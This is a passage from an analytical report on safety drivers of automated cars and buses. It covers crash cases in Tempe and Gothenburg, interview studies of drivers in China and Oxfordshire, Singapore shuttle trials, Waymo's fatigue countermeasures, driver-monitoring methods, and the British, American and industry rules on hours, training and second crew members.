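| Gothenburg shuttle, 2021 | No sign of failure | Unknown | Stopped by hand, too late to prevent contact | Worked |

The safety driver's attention clearly failed only in the Tempe crash. An attention monitor would have been valuable there, but it would probably have detected no lapse in Gothenburg in 2026. The Gothenburg driver needed a clearer rule about when to take over, and perhaps practice in predicting what the bus would do.

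### The takeovers nobody investigates

Investigators examine crashes, while successful takeovers are mostly recorded only in the company's logs. Crash reports are therefore a poor guide to how often safety drivers fail. To see how large the distortion can be, suppose that 1,000 situations arise in which the vehicle will crash unless the driver steps in, and that the driver is distracted in 100 of them.

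| | Situations | Share the driver misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver attentive | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| Driver distracted | 100 | 50% | 50 |

In this example, safety drivers are attentive 90 per cent of the time and prevent 941 crashes. But distracted drivers account for 50 of the 59 crashes that do occur, or 85 per cent, so someone who read only the crash reports might wrongly conclude that safety drivers are nearly always distracted and do little good.

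The Tempe investigation documented lapses and encounters that did not end in a crash, which are rarely recorded. Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road during her previous lap. Nothing happened, and nobody would have known about it if she had not later hit someone. By then, Uber's cars had driven that loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Vasquez and other drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the automation was driving. Each time, the car avoided the pedestrian, the driver took over or the pedestrian got out of the way, but nobody has published how often each of these happened.

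It is therefore impossible to say whether looking down for a third of the time was unusual among Uber's drivers. The 18 drivers managers caught cannot be used to estimate a rate either, because managers mostly checked drivers someone had already reported.

Whether a mistake is discovered also depends on luck. If the tram in Gothenburg had been 30 metres further back, the same light braking and hard stop would probably only have jolted the passengers. To learn from such events, an operator has to record hard stops that cause no harm and review video from randomly chosen ordinary trips.

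Outsiders may learn very little even from an incident that is reported to a regulator. On 23 October 2025, seven months before the tram collision, the safety driver of Vy's Gothenburg bus reported an incident during a test drive at low speed in clear weather. An Adastec technician and about six Vy employees were also on board. The Machine Record's *An incident with Vy's autonomous bus on Underåsgatan in Gothenburg* describes the report that the transport agency later released. The report mentions a damage claim and a replacement mount for a lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. Vy asked Adastec whether the bus would be safe to run after the repair and how Vy could be sure that only obstacle avoidance was involved. In the released copy, the space for Adastec's answers is blank, and the report does not describe what the bus hit or what the safety driver did.

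## Safety drivers' own accounts and bus trials

Vehicle logs record when a safety driver took over, but seldom why or how long the driver hesitated, so researchers have to ask the drivers. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers in China between March and July 2022, each for about an hour by voice call. The drivers had worked for eight companies, supervising Level 3 and Level 4 cars on city streets, and had done the job for between six months and five and a half years. Nine had since left, which may have made them freer to criticise. Chu and colleagues found participants through professional groups, social media and personal contacts, so the number who reported an experience is a poor guide to how common it is among safety drivers in general.

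### Learning where the car fails

The companies trained recruits for a few weeks to a few months, starting on closed proving grounds and ending on busy public roads beside a coach or senior driver. The exams could be strict, and one driver said about half of their group had failed. Even so, many drivers found the theory hard to use in an emergency. One company had warned its drivers that the radar often misses low objects, but a driver there learned to act on the warning only after being shocked by an obstacle in the road. Another driver needed about a year to get to know the car.

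This resembles error training, except that the mistake happens in traffic and often nobody explains the right answer. Drivers also have to start learning again with each software update. Engineers usually gave them only a rough idea of what had changed, and did not know themselves when the new version might malfunction. One engineer, working remotely, told a driver that the car was fixed, but the driver almost hit an obstacle when testing it. A briefing can't cover faults that nobody has found yet, so a company should test each update on a closed track before asking a safety driver to supervise it in traffic.

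Some drivers knew about faults that their companies had not fixed. One had reported several times, without result, that the car had problems at a particular intersection. Others did not report their suspicions because they were not engineers and feared looking foolish.

The drivers also described hazards that hazard training usually leaves out. People deliberately stopped in front of the test cars to see how they would react, and taxi drivers bullied them when automation replacing drivers was heavily in the news. Because the cars were slow and braked readily, safety drivers had to keep checking the road behind, which one participant said novices sometimes failed to do. The tram in Gothenburg hit the bus from behind after the bus braked in this way.

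### When to take over, and who takes the blame

Companies gave their drivers opposite instructions about when to take over. One wanted drivers to be slower to take over, because a prompt takeover hides what the car would have done wrong. At another, the manager told drivers to take over as soon as anything felt wrong. In signal detection theory, each company was setting its drivers' criterion, meaning how much evidence of a problem they needed before acting. The two companies' takeover counts would therefore differ even if their cars were equally good.

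Drivers also had personal reasons for taking over or holding back. One occasionally let the car keep behaving strangely on an empty road, out of curiosity. Some were embarrassed by the car's mistakes and took over to hide them from other road users.

Drivers said that in real danger they forgot about the company's wishes. Twenty-one of the 26 preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the automation might be making the right decision. The drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track had left it to the car. The Chinese drivers had better reason not to wait, because they had seen their cars fail many times. But they were describing what they would do. Before the test, most of the Volvo drivers would probably also have said that they would brake for a car stopped in their lane.

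Chinese traffic law held the safety driver responsible for violations, including those that the automation alone caused. A company might pay the driver compensation, but the lost licence points could limit the driver's chances of other driving work. Eight participants said their companies would punish or even dismiss them for an accident, and two-thirds thought their company divided responsibility unfairly. At one company, a senior driver who had trained a newcomer was also held responsible for the newcomer's accidents.

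Some companies reduced the driver's share of the blame if the automation was in control when the crash happened, which gives drivers a reason not to take over. One participant explained that a driver who takes over at the last moment may be responsible for having been involved, but that doing nothing is a failure to do the job. Participants insisted that they would intervene anyway, though few people would admit to an interviewer that they wouldn't. An employer could avoid the problem by judging what the driver could see and do throughout the approach to the crash, instead of who had control at impact.

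### Six bus drivers in Oxfordshire

For buses, the most detailed account comes from MultiCAV, a British project that ran an automated electric minibus near Didcot in 2023. Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed all six safety operators twice and their trainer once. The minibus first ran for five weeks around a business park with a 20 mph limit, then for seven weeks between the park and Didcot's railway station, partly on a 40 mph road.

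First Bus advertised the safety driver job on a noticeboard at one of its depots. It chose applicants by their experience, their collisions in the past five years, complaints from the public and their attitude to the trial. The six safety drivers had driven buses for 4 to 16 years.

The safety drivers' training took less than two days. They tried the minibus on a former airfield, spent a morning in a classroom and then practised on the route. The trainer put the airfield first so that the classroom session would explain things they had already felt from the driver's seat. The road session lasted four hours for the whole group, or about 40 minutes each if they shared the time equally. They took no exam and needed only two satisfactory circuits to qualify. The trainer worked for Fusion Processing, which built the automated driving system, and reused material from earlier projects, including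 the Scottish bus service CAVForth.

The trainer and the operators all thought the training was sufficient. Flower and colleagues conclude that experienced bus drivers can move into the role quickly, without the psychological tests and simulator sessions considered in the project's earlier research review. That may well be true of working the controls, but nobody measured where the operators looked or how quickly they took over, so their satisfaction is the main evidence that the training worked.

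The six drivers also had reasons to be positive. First Bus had picked them partly for their attitude, and they were eager to join the next phase. The university that interviewed them was a partner in the project, alongside First Bus and Fusion Processing. They still reported problems, which makes those reports more believable.

Operators found the first days on the road the hardest. One was so alarmed by how fast the minibus accelerated that he took control at every junction and roundabout. Several worried about its lane position, which was sometimes too close to the kerb and sometimes too far out. They relaxed as they learned how it drove. By the end of the first service, one operator would let it drift until it began to cross the white line. Another realised that it had never hit the kerb with him on board because he had always taken over. In the last week he held back, and it still did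 not touch the kerb.

Some of this leniency is necessary for learning, because a driver who always takes over never finds out what the bus would have done, but it can go too far. During the second service, the minibus mounted the kerb at a roundabout, and the operator did not take over at once because it often ran close and usually corrected itself. The delay could have injured anyone standing there. Flower and colleagues report that neither service had a safety incident or near miss, so apparently nobody counted mounting the kerb as either.

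The operators had also learned the minibus's faults in detail. It braked harshly near an old power station, swerved away from branches beside the fast road and once crept forward at a T-junction when it should have waited. The local authority had the branches cut back. One operator discovered that pressing icons on the control screen in the wrong order could cause hard braking, and Fusion Processing corrected the fault. A log might record hard braking at the same place every day, but the operators could explain the cause and knew when to expect it.

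### Takeovers for safety, comfort and progress

The operators' reasons for taking over show how little a bare count of takeovers reveals about safety.

| Reason for manual control | Examples from the MultiCAV services |
|---|---|
| Safety | The minibus creeps out at a junction, or is on the wrong side of the road with traffic coming |
| Passenger comfort | The operator takes over before a place where the minibus usually brakes harshly |
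| Progress | The minibus is slow in heavy traffic and is holding up the drivers behind |
| A known limit of the system | Roadworks, a bridge with traffic signals, or a stationary vehicle that the minibus will not pass by itself |

On the second service, operators took over less often for safety and mainly for comfort and progress. They took over more often at peak times or with passengers on board, and let the minibus drive almost the whole route when it was empty and the road was quiet. Much of the rush-hour increase came from there being more people for the minibus's driving to bother, so the totals alone don't show that the automation became more dangerous.

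*Inside Punggol's Autonomous Shuttle Trial*, by LKYCIC, a Singapore research centre whose staff rode one of the shuttles, describes a takeover made only to get the shuttles moving again. Two automated shuttles met on a narrow path, one entering as the other was leaving, and blocked each other. The safety operator on one of them steered it out of the way by hand.

Comfort and safety are harder to separate. One MultiCAV operator complained that other drivers followed too closely, unaware that the minibus might brake without warning, and wanted a sign on the back telling them to keep their distance. With a car that close behind, taking over to prevent a hard stop can also prevent a collision. If the safety driver in Gothenburg had taken over to pass the tour bus smoothly, it would probably have looked like a takeover for comfort. Whoever reviews takeovers could ask drivers for their reasons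 at the end of each run, when they still remember them and no longer have to watch the road.

The MultiCAV figures come from the operators' memories, because Flower and colleagues did not compare them with the minibus's logs:

| | Business park circuit | Station route |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a round trip | About 12 minutes | About 40 minutes (10 km) |
| Takeovers per round trip | Two to four, according to three operators | One or two, according to one operator |
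| Average time between takeovers | 3 to 6 minutes | 20 to 40 minutes |

The figures for the first route exclude places where the operators always had to drive by hand. A fourth operator took over less often than the other three on the same route, so the rate depended on the person as well as the minibus. Even on the second route, operators took over every 5 to 10 kilometres, far more often than Waymo's safety drivers did around Phoenix.

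### Attention and fatigue

Safety drivers' accounts of their own attention conflict with much of the experimental evidence. Twenty-four of the 26 drivers in China said they had to be much more attentive when supervising than when driving manually. Few mentioned any decline over time, and some said their concentration improved the longer they drove.

Unpredictable city traffic and imperfect software are better explanations for this than the regular breaks that Chu and colleagues suggest. The drivers seldom spent more than an hour at the wheel without a break, but an hourly break would come too late to prevent most of the decline found in the laboratory. The drivers may also have assumed they were monitoring well because they were working hard at it. Greenlee's participants found monitoring hard work and still got worse at it. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have been unwilling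 to admit to lapses.

Constant readiness puts a strain on drivers that a takeover log would not show. One driver in China described the work as "very brain-intensive" and felt very tired at the end of the day. Another prayed every morning to come home safely. The MultiCAV operators, however, felt less tired than after an ordinary bus shift. They gave several reasons, including shorter spells at the wheel, fewer passengers and no cash to handle. Only some of these reasons were related to automation.

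A safety operator could finish a shift feeling fresher than usual but have been less fit to deal with an emergency during it. Calvert, Parkin and colleagues (2019), in *Potential challenges facing persons-in-charge of automated buses*, the evidence review for MultiCAV, describe an experiment by Saxby and colleagues on two kinds of fatigue. Active fatigue, which comes from continually adjusting the controls, left people distressed and overloaded. Passive fatigue, which comes from monitoring with little to do, left them less engaged, and only passive fatigue made them worse at braking or steering in an emergency. Calvert and colleagues suggest that ordinary bus drivers may be prone to active fatigue and safety operators to passive fatigue.

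The MultiCAV operators worked in pairs, usually two days a week, from 7 am to 6.30 pm with two half-hour breaks. They were originally meant to swap places every two hours, but they found the work intensive at first and changed to one hour, then went back to two within four days. None reported trouble concentrating, and most said they could manage longer, since they were used to driving ordinary buses for four hours at a time. Flower and colleagues conclude that longer shifts may be possible where the surroundings are equally stimulating.

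On the business park circuit, runs lasted about 12 minutes and started every 15 minutes, so a two-hour stint was made up of eight short watches with breaks of about three minutes. Operators who took over two to four times a run would have done so 16 to 32 times in a stint. Operators also had to press icons at crossings. Flower and colleagues point out that the system's limitations may have helped the operators perform better than they would have with a perfect vehicle. The minibus was in the second region of Koopman and Osyk's scheme, where failures are frequent enough to keep the driver attentive.

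Calvert and colleagues warn that commercial services would involve longer shifts and, ideally, better vehicles than trials do. Drivers would therefore have to watch for longer with less to do. A driver's ability to concentrate for four hours while steering an ordinary bus is weak evidence that the same person can supervise a good automated bus for that long.

### Passengers and the second crew member

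Passengers can distract a safety driver in a way that people outside a test car cannot. In the minibus trial, passengers were curious about the vehicle, and the operators enjoyed talking to them. One operator thought he might have given them a little more attention than he would on an ordinary bus. Nobody described this as a problem, but for most of the trial a colleague was there to answer questions while the operator at the wheel watched the road.

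By the second service, most of the six operators felt confident enough to work without a colleague, and First Bus agreed to let them choose. A lone operator would have to answer passengers and would have nobody else watching the road. It was hard for the operators to judge what they would lose by working alone, because they could not know about hazards that they and their colleague had both missed, and a colleague's presence may have prevented lapses without either person noticing. Uber gave up the same safeguard when it had its drivers work alone.

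### Safety operators in Singapore

In September 2026, safety operators in Singapore rejected the idea that they "sit there and do nothing", according to CNA's *Autonomous vehicle safety operators debunk misconceptions* (2026). Their duties include giving feedback on the vehicle's performance and learning to drive with the steering wheel on the left. Singapore's traffic also keeps to the left, so the driver sits on the kerb side with a poorer view past a large vehicle ahead, and even an experienced driver may have to relearn where to look.

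According to the Ministry of Transport's *Automated & autonomous vehicles*, automated shuttles have run in Punggol, a residential district, since September 2025 and have carried the public since April 2026. The Straits Times (2025) reported that the ride-hailing company Grab trained more than ten of its former drivers as safety operators, including a 55-year-old who had driven private-hire cars for nine years. Companies in China tended to prefer younger recruits, and 24 of Chu's 26 participants were under 40. This preference seems to have been based on assumptions about reflexes and willingness to learn, and Chu and colleagues found no solid evidence that younger people do the job better.

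Sarah Ahmad, another former private-hire driver, at first felt awkward sitting in the driver's seat and watching the vehicle move by itself, according to Berita Harian's *Wanita pertama raih sijil operator AV, tukar bidang daripada pemandu PHV* (2026).

Operators also help engineers adapt systems tuned for roads elsewhere. *Behind Autonomous Vehicle Familiarisation* (2026), an account by the employer ComfortDelGro, gives the example of a vehicle that hesitates so long at a junction without signals that it disrupts traffic. The operator documents this, and engineers adjust the software. The company presents this process as running smoothly, but the driver in China who kept reporting the same intersection shows that it can fail. An employer's brochure is unlikely to mention such failures.

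Bus drivers in Singapore who may one day become safety operators have mixed feelings about the job. One with 18 years' experience told the union federation NTUC that he had prevented accidents by instinct and judgement, and that technology could not replace human awareness. Tan Lee Kun, a chief bus captain with 15 years' experience, said he would look forward to the chance to become a safety operator. Neither had yet done the work. The first driver's instincts come from years of active driving, and he would have fewer chances to use them when supervising an automated bus.

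Operators who speak to the press tend to be confident in their vehicles. In January 2026, Mothership (2026) quoted Ahmad as saying that the shuttles slow down and stop for pedestrians, and reported that those on one route had driven more than 10,000 km without incident. In November, a Grab vehicle on trial in Punggol nearly hit a girl at a crossing, and the transport authority ordered the company to narrow its testing (Chen, 2026, *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl*). The authority's first quarterly report on automated vehicles covered seven incidents since July. None caused injuries, and the authority considered two of them breaches of traffic rules (Lim, 2026, *Seven autonomous vehicle incidents flagged in LTA's first report*). Ahmad may have described her own trips accurately, but no single operator is likely to see enough rare failures to know how often they happen. Even 10,000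 km without an incident is compatible with a true rate of about one every 3,300 km.

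## Company programmes, standards and rules

Companies can choose safety drivers carefully, limit their hours, film them and take them off the road when they are tired. There is little published evidence that any of these measures makes drivers miss fewer hazards. In 2022 Waymo published a plan by Favaro and colleagues for managing fatigue among the specialists who supervise its test cars. The plan describes 20 countermeasures and gives reasons for many of them.

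Waymo's plan has five groups of countermeasures: education; awareness and reporting; real-time vigilance assessment; supplemental engagement (small tasks that keep the driver involved); and adaptive scheduling. It deals mainly with drowsiness and other involuntary lapses. Much of it consists of recommendations to other companies, including the partners that employ the safety drivers, so it is often unclear which measures Waymo itself uses.

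### One drowsy driver, step by step

Specialists are trained in defensive driving, in the automation, and in what causes fatigue and how to recognise it. New specialists work with a colleague on board until they pass an assessment to drive alone. The fatigue lessons may help a specialist who has slept badly before a shift notice that they are tired, but they can't make up for the lost sleep.

Before setting off, the driver rates their sleepiness over the past five minutes in a short online survey, from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (extremely sleepy). If the rating is 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or above, the driver and supervisor should consider an extra break, after which the driver takes the survey again. Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use the scores to judge performance, because drivers would then have a reason to claim to be alert.

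Even an honest sleepiness rating can miss reduced vigilance, which can set in well before a person feels sleepy. A driver might feel fine at the depot, rate their sleepiness as 4 and set off.

On a quiet road, the driver stops commenting on the car's driving and has no reason to touch the controls. If this lasts long enough, the software asks a question aloud about the driving conditions, and the driver answers by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The driver may ignore the question if the road needs attention. A missed answer can prompt another question, and after a second miss, support staff may call, check the video or suggest a break.

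Favaro and colleagues cite research in which tasks like these improved driving and alertness, but they acknowledge that the benefit is brief, so the questions recur. The kind of question they give as an example has weaker support, because only general-knowledge questions helped in Mishler and Chen's experiment. A missed answer is a useful warning sign, but a correct one is less informative because a driver may press a button while paying little attention to traffic.

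When a camera facing the driver detects slow blinks, it triggers a tone, a flashing light and a vibration in the seat. It also sends the video to several trained people, who independently rate the driver's drowsiness on a five-level scale. Rubbing the face or eyes suggests moderate drowsiness. Closing the eyes for two seconds or longer counts as very drowsy. Closing them for more than four seconds, in which time a bus at 50 km/h travels 56 metres, counts as extremely drowsy.

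The raters also periodically check video of all drivers without knowing which clips the camera has flagged, so an alarm can't influence their judgement. If one rater sees severe drowsiness during a routine check, a supervisor should act at once, without waiting for the other raters to confirm it.

The supervisor calls the driver and may recommend a break. In a serious case, the driver stops and the company sends someone to fetch the driver and the car. The driver can then do other work away from the road, and having that option makes it easier for drivers to admit they are tired. The employer may also review the driver's shifts. If start times have to change, Favaro and colleagues recommend moving them later from day to day, because people sleep better than when shifts move earlier. If the drowsiness keeps recurring, the employer can retrain the driver or suspend them from supervising automated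 cars.

A driver who accidentally touches a pedal, for instance after hitting a pothole, may switch off the automation without noticing, leaving nobody driving. Drowsiness makes this danger worse. The car also alerts the driver when control changes, and again if the driver still does nothing. These alerts could be valuable on the Connecticut buses, where safety drivers hold a foot over a brake pedal that switches the automation off.

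### What Waymo has published about results

Waymo has published figures from its early trial with Google employees, but none on how well the fatigue plan works. Favaro and colleagues do not report how often specialists become drowsy, how many cases the camera misses or how often the raters agree. Their graph of one driver's survey scores over a shift is only an illustration.

They acknowledge that most research on these countermeasures concerns tasks other than supervising advanced automation. Since no single measure has proved good enough, they recommend using several that overlap. That is sensible, but overlapping measures help only if they fail on different occasions. The survey, the camera and the raters could all miss a driver who is awake and facing forward but thinking about something else.

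Waymo's method could produce some of the missing figures. If raters found 20 drowsy drivers in randomly chosen video, and the camera had flagged 15 of them, the camera would be detecting about 75 per cent of the cases that people can see. Publishing that figure would help other companies decide how much to rely on such a camera.

### How a driver monitoring system infers attention

A driver monitoring system estimates the driver's state from signs its sensors can measure. *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring* (Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck, 2021) organises the methods covered in 56 earlier reviews. Gaze helps to detect distraction. Blinks and PERCLOS, the share of time that the eyelids are mostly closed, help to detect drowsiness. In an ordinary car, a system can also use vehicle data such as steering movements, speed and position in the lane.

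Vehicle data become less useful for monitoring the driver as automation does more of the driving. Halin and colleagues point out that speed cannot be used to assess the driver when cruise control sets it. On a Level 4 bus the software does nearly all the steering and braking, so a monitoring system has to rely on the driver's face and body, or on responses to questions like Waymo's.

A camera that measures only gaze cannot tell whether the driver is looking at anything important. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, tried to solve this by comparing the direction of the driver's head with what the car had detected outside. Seven people played the part of safety drivers and completed 25 laps of a route in Sydney between them. The analysis concentrated on a busy T-junction and had four steps:

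1. An infrared camera filmed the driver, and software worked out which way the head was facing from the outer corners of the eyes and the angles of the jaw.
2. The car's cameras and lidar located vehicles and pedestrians up to 15 metres ahead and 10 metres to either side.
3. The software counted an object as observed if the driver's head pointed towards it. An object slightly to one side, in the driver's peripheral vision, counted half.
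4. A clustering program sorted the laps into "regular" and "low" attention, using the shares of vehicles and pedestrians that the driver had observed.

All seven drivers were in the regular group on their first lap, but four were in the low group on their second. Of the 25 laps, 10 were in the low group. Gerling Konrad and colleagues suggest that drivers paid less attention as they grew more confident in the car, and take this pattern as support for their measure.

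The study does not report an accuracy rate and had no independent measure, such as missed hazards, to check the labels against. The program was set to find two groups and would have done so even if every driver had been attentive, so "low" means only lower than on other laps. Drivers may also have needed to look around less once they knew the junction. The system tracks the head, not the eyes, and is not designed to detect drowsiness.

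Another weakness of the method is that it gives drivers no credit for checking latent hazards, such as the empty ground beside a concrete pillar, because the sensors have nothing to detect there. It also gives no credit for looking at a pedestrian the sensors have missed, although this is when the driver's attention matters most. On a fixed route, an operator could correct the first problem by adding known hazard locations to the map.

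Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms if drowsiness is rare. Suppose drivers are drowsy in 10 of 1,000 hours, and the system detects nine of those hours but also raises an alarm in 5 per cent of the others. It will flag about 59 hours, and about 50 of those will be false alarms. Drivers who get that many may stop taking them seriously, which is a good reason to have people check the video. But the people checking are watching for rare events too, so their attention may decline, and an employer would need to limit their shifts as well.

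A driver can be watching the road and still not be ready to act. In Volvo experiments led by Trent Victor, drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. Victor later helped write Waymo's plan, and he and his colleagues there argue that monitoring should also assess whether the driver understands the need to act. A camera cannot measure this directly, but a bus operator could record whether the driver's foot is over the brake near a known hazard. Foot position is better evidence of readiness than watching the road, although it does not show that the driver will brake in time.

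### Hours and breaks

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published a best practice for test drivers of Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles (AVSC, 2019). It suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving, adjusted for the difficulty of the route, the maturity of the system and how rested the driver is. It also says that companies should set a written limit on working hours in any 24-hour period, and that drivers should feel free to take more breaks when they need them.

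AVSC says there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers. It cites American limits in other jobs, such as eight or nine hours of flying for pilots, ten hours at the wheel for drivers carrying passengers and twelve hours for railway staff. These limits may prevent exhaustion, but they were not set for people supervising automated road vehicles.

A break every two hours also comes too late to prevent most of the vigilance decrement. A company could divide the same total rest into five-minute breaks after every 40 minutes of automated driving. This is fairly easy on a bus route, because the driver can rest or swap with a colleague at the terminus. No trial has yet shown that this schedule makes safety drivers miss fewer hazards, but it fits the laboratory evidence better. Shorter, more frequent breaks would not help much with lost sleep, so a company would still need to limit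 the length of the whole shift.

Pay may also affect whether drivers take breaks. AVSC notes that American law counts rest periods of about 5 to 20 minutes as working time. A driver who stops for 15 minutes should therefore not lose pay.

### A second crew member

AVSC recommends having at least two people on board during early testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while a colleague monitors the system and takes notes. Favaro and colleagues agree that a second specialist can help, but give four reasons not to rely on one to detect fatigue:

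- The second specialist sits beside the driver, faces forward and cannot see the driver's face clearly. Other duties may also take up their attention.
- Colleagues may be reluctant to report each other. Some specialists were proud of not looking tired, and some timed their breaks to suit their colleague instead of themselves.
- Drivers may take less responsibility for noticing their own fatigue because they expect the colleague to speak up.
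- The second specialist can get tired too, especially with nothing to do except watch the driver.

These observations come from Waymo's own investigations and discussions with specialists, and Favaro and colleagues give no numbers. Waymo also has a financial reason to prefer one person per car. Still, the third problem could matter a great deal. If two people each miss one hazard in ten, and their lapses are unrelated, they will both miss the same hazard 1 per cent of the time. If having a colleague makes each of them relax and miss three in ten, the figure rises to 9 per cent, which removes most of the benefit of a second person.

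A second person has to warn the driver, and there may not be time for that when someone steps into the road. They may be more useful for discouraging phone use and noticing hazards that develop slowly. The case for a second person is strongest when the software is new or the route is unfamiliar, provided the two have clearly separate duties.

AVSC advises crews to talk only about the safe operation of the vehicle, while Favaro and colleagues suggest conversation or even singing as remedies for fatigue. The experiments give some support to brief, occasional talk, so a complete ban on other subjects may go too far. This reasoning does not extend to long conversations with passengers, particularly on a busy street.

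### Planned failures

Drivers who rarely see the automation fail need another way to practise. AVSC recommends starting on a closed course with staged traffic situations in which the trainers know what the vehicle will do. The trainers then introduce situations beyond the system's abilities, or run it in a degraded state, so that the trainee has to recognise the problem and take over. Simulators can cover failures that are too dangerous to stage with a real vehicle. Refresher training should include the skills drivers seldom use on the road.

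The laboratory work on training with frequent signals somewhat supports this. But one demonstration of failure may not be enough, since it wasn't enough for some of the Volvo drivers.

AVSC advises companies never to inject faults on public roads. This is right, since a driver who missed the fault could kill someone, but it means companies cannot use staged faults to test drivers in ordinary service. A company could come closer to those conditions by testing drivers on a track at the end of a normal two-hour spell, without telling them when the fault will come. Most training takes place when drivers are fresh and expecting trouble, so it probably makes their performance look better than it is in service.

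### Voluntary standards

AVSC's best practice is voluntary. Much of its content is also in SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (J3018, 2020). J3018 remains current and is a recommended practice for testing Level 3 to Level 5 prototypes with a safety driver on board. SAE International advises managers to explain any update that affects how the vehicle performs and to pair new test drivers with experienced ones.

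Favaro and colleagues object to J3018's suggestion that drivers of late-stage prototypes may need less specialised training than drivers of early ones. They accept that drivers may need less training on the system's technical limitations, but warn that drivers have less to do as the automation improves, which increases the risk of fatigue and complacency. AVSC likewise expects monitoring of drivers to become more important as failures become rarer. Koopman and Osyk's argument about degraded supervision supports this view, so companies should not reduce training and monitoring merely because their software has improved.

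Britain's national standards body, BSI, publishes a separate guide, PAS 1884, *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* (2021), which gives advice on selecting, training and monitoring safety drivers, including those who stand outside the vehicle but keep it in sight. Its companion standard, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), sets requirements for a safety case, the documented argument that a trial is safe enough to run. The standard covers whether the driver can reliably override the automation, both in an emergency and when taking over early.

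### What the law requires

In Britain, a company doesn't need a permit to run a trial with a safety driver on public roads, but the law requires insurance, a roadworthy vehicle and a driver or operator who is ready, able and willing to resume control. The UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) confirms that these trials still need a safety driver and sets out a separate application process for services without one.

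The UK government's *Code of Practice* combines these legal duties with guidance. The government revised it in June 2026 to simplify and clarify the safety driver requirements, according to the Department for Transport's page *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), which the department updates with each edition. The table compares AVSC's advice with the November 2023 edition, so a company planning a trial now should check the details against the new text.

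| | AVSC | UK code, 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | At least three years' driving experience; no serious traffic violation or felony in the past three years; a drug test and interviews about attitude to safety | The right licence for the vehicle, required by law on public roads; several years' experience recommended |
| Training | Classroom, closed course and supervised road driving, with written and practical tests | Preferably extensive track experience; practice in switching between automated and manual driving |
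| Hours | A written limit set by the company, with 15-minute breaks every two hours as a baseline | Procedures to prevent fatigue, which could include daily limits; no fixed number of hours |
| Second person | At least two people on board in early testing | The company should consider a back-up driver |
| Monitoring | Recordings of the driver, with either live warnings or periodic review | A process to monitor situation awareness and record distraction |

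Everything in the AVSC column is voluntary. In the UK column, only the licence is a legal requirement, but a court deciding who is liable may consider a company's failure to follow the code's guidance. Following it does not guarantee protection either. Ordinary traffic law, including the ban on watching a screen unrelated to the journey, still applies while the vehicle drives itself.

Neither AVSC nor the UK government sets a minimum for how often a safety driver must notice a failure in time. AVSC requires trainees to pass tests but lets the company set the pass mark. An outside audit can check whether a company follows its own procedures. AVSC reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD did this for the self-driving car developer Argo AI in 2021. Such audits are worth doing, since Uber did not always enforce its own phone policy, but they don't show whether the procedures work.

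In California, a company that tests automated vehicles with a safety driver needs a "drivered testing permit" from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The permit requires a test driver to be present on public roads. The state adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect in stages. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that public bodies and universities may now operate automated transit vehicles weighing up to 14,001 pounds (about 6.4 tonnes) when fully loaded. This limit allows shuttles and minibuses but not full-size city buses.

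In Britain, the safety driver of a bus on a public road also needs a bus licence, even if the bus drives itself the whole way, and the operator must comply with the normal rules for passenger services. For vehicles limited to 15 mph away from public roads, the 2023 code allowed the supervisor to have only an emergency stop control. This is a poor substitute for a brake pedal on a shuttle with standing passengers, because the supervisor cannot slow the vehicle gently.

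Sweden's regulator revoked the Gothenburg bus's permit, and Singapore's made Grab narrow its testing. Both acted on how the trials had performed on the road, which is a better test of a safety driver programme than its written procedures, but only after something had gone wrong.
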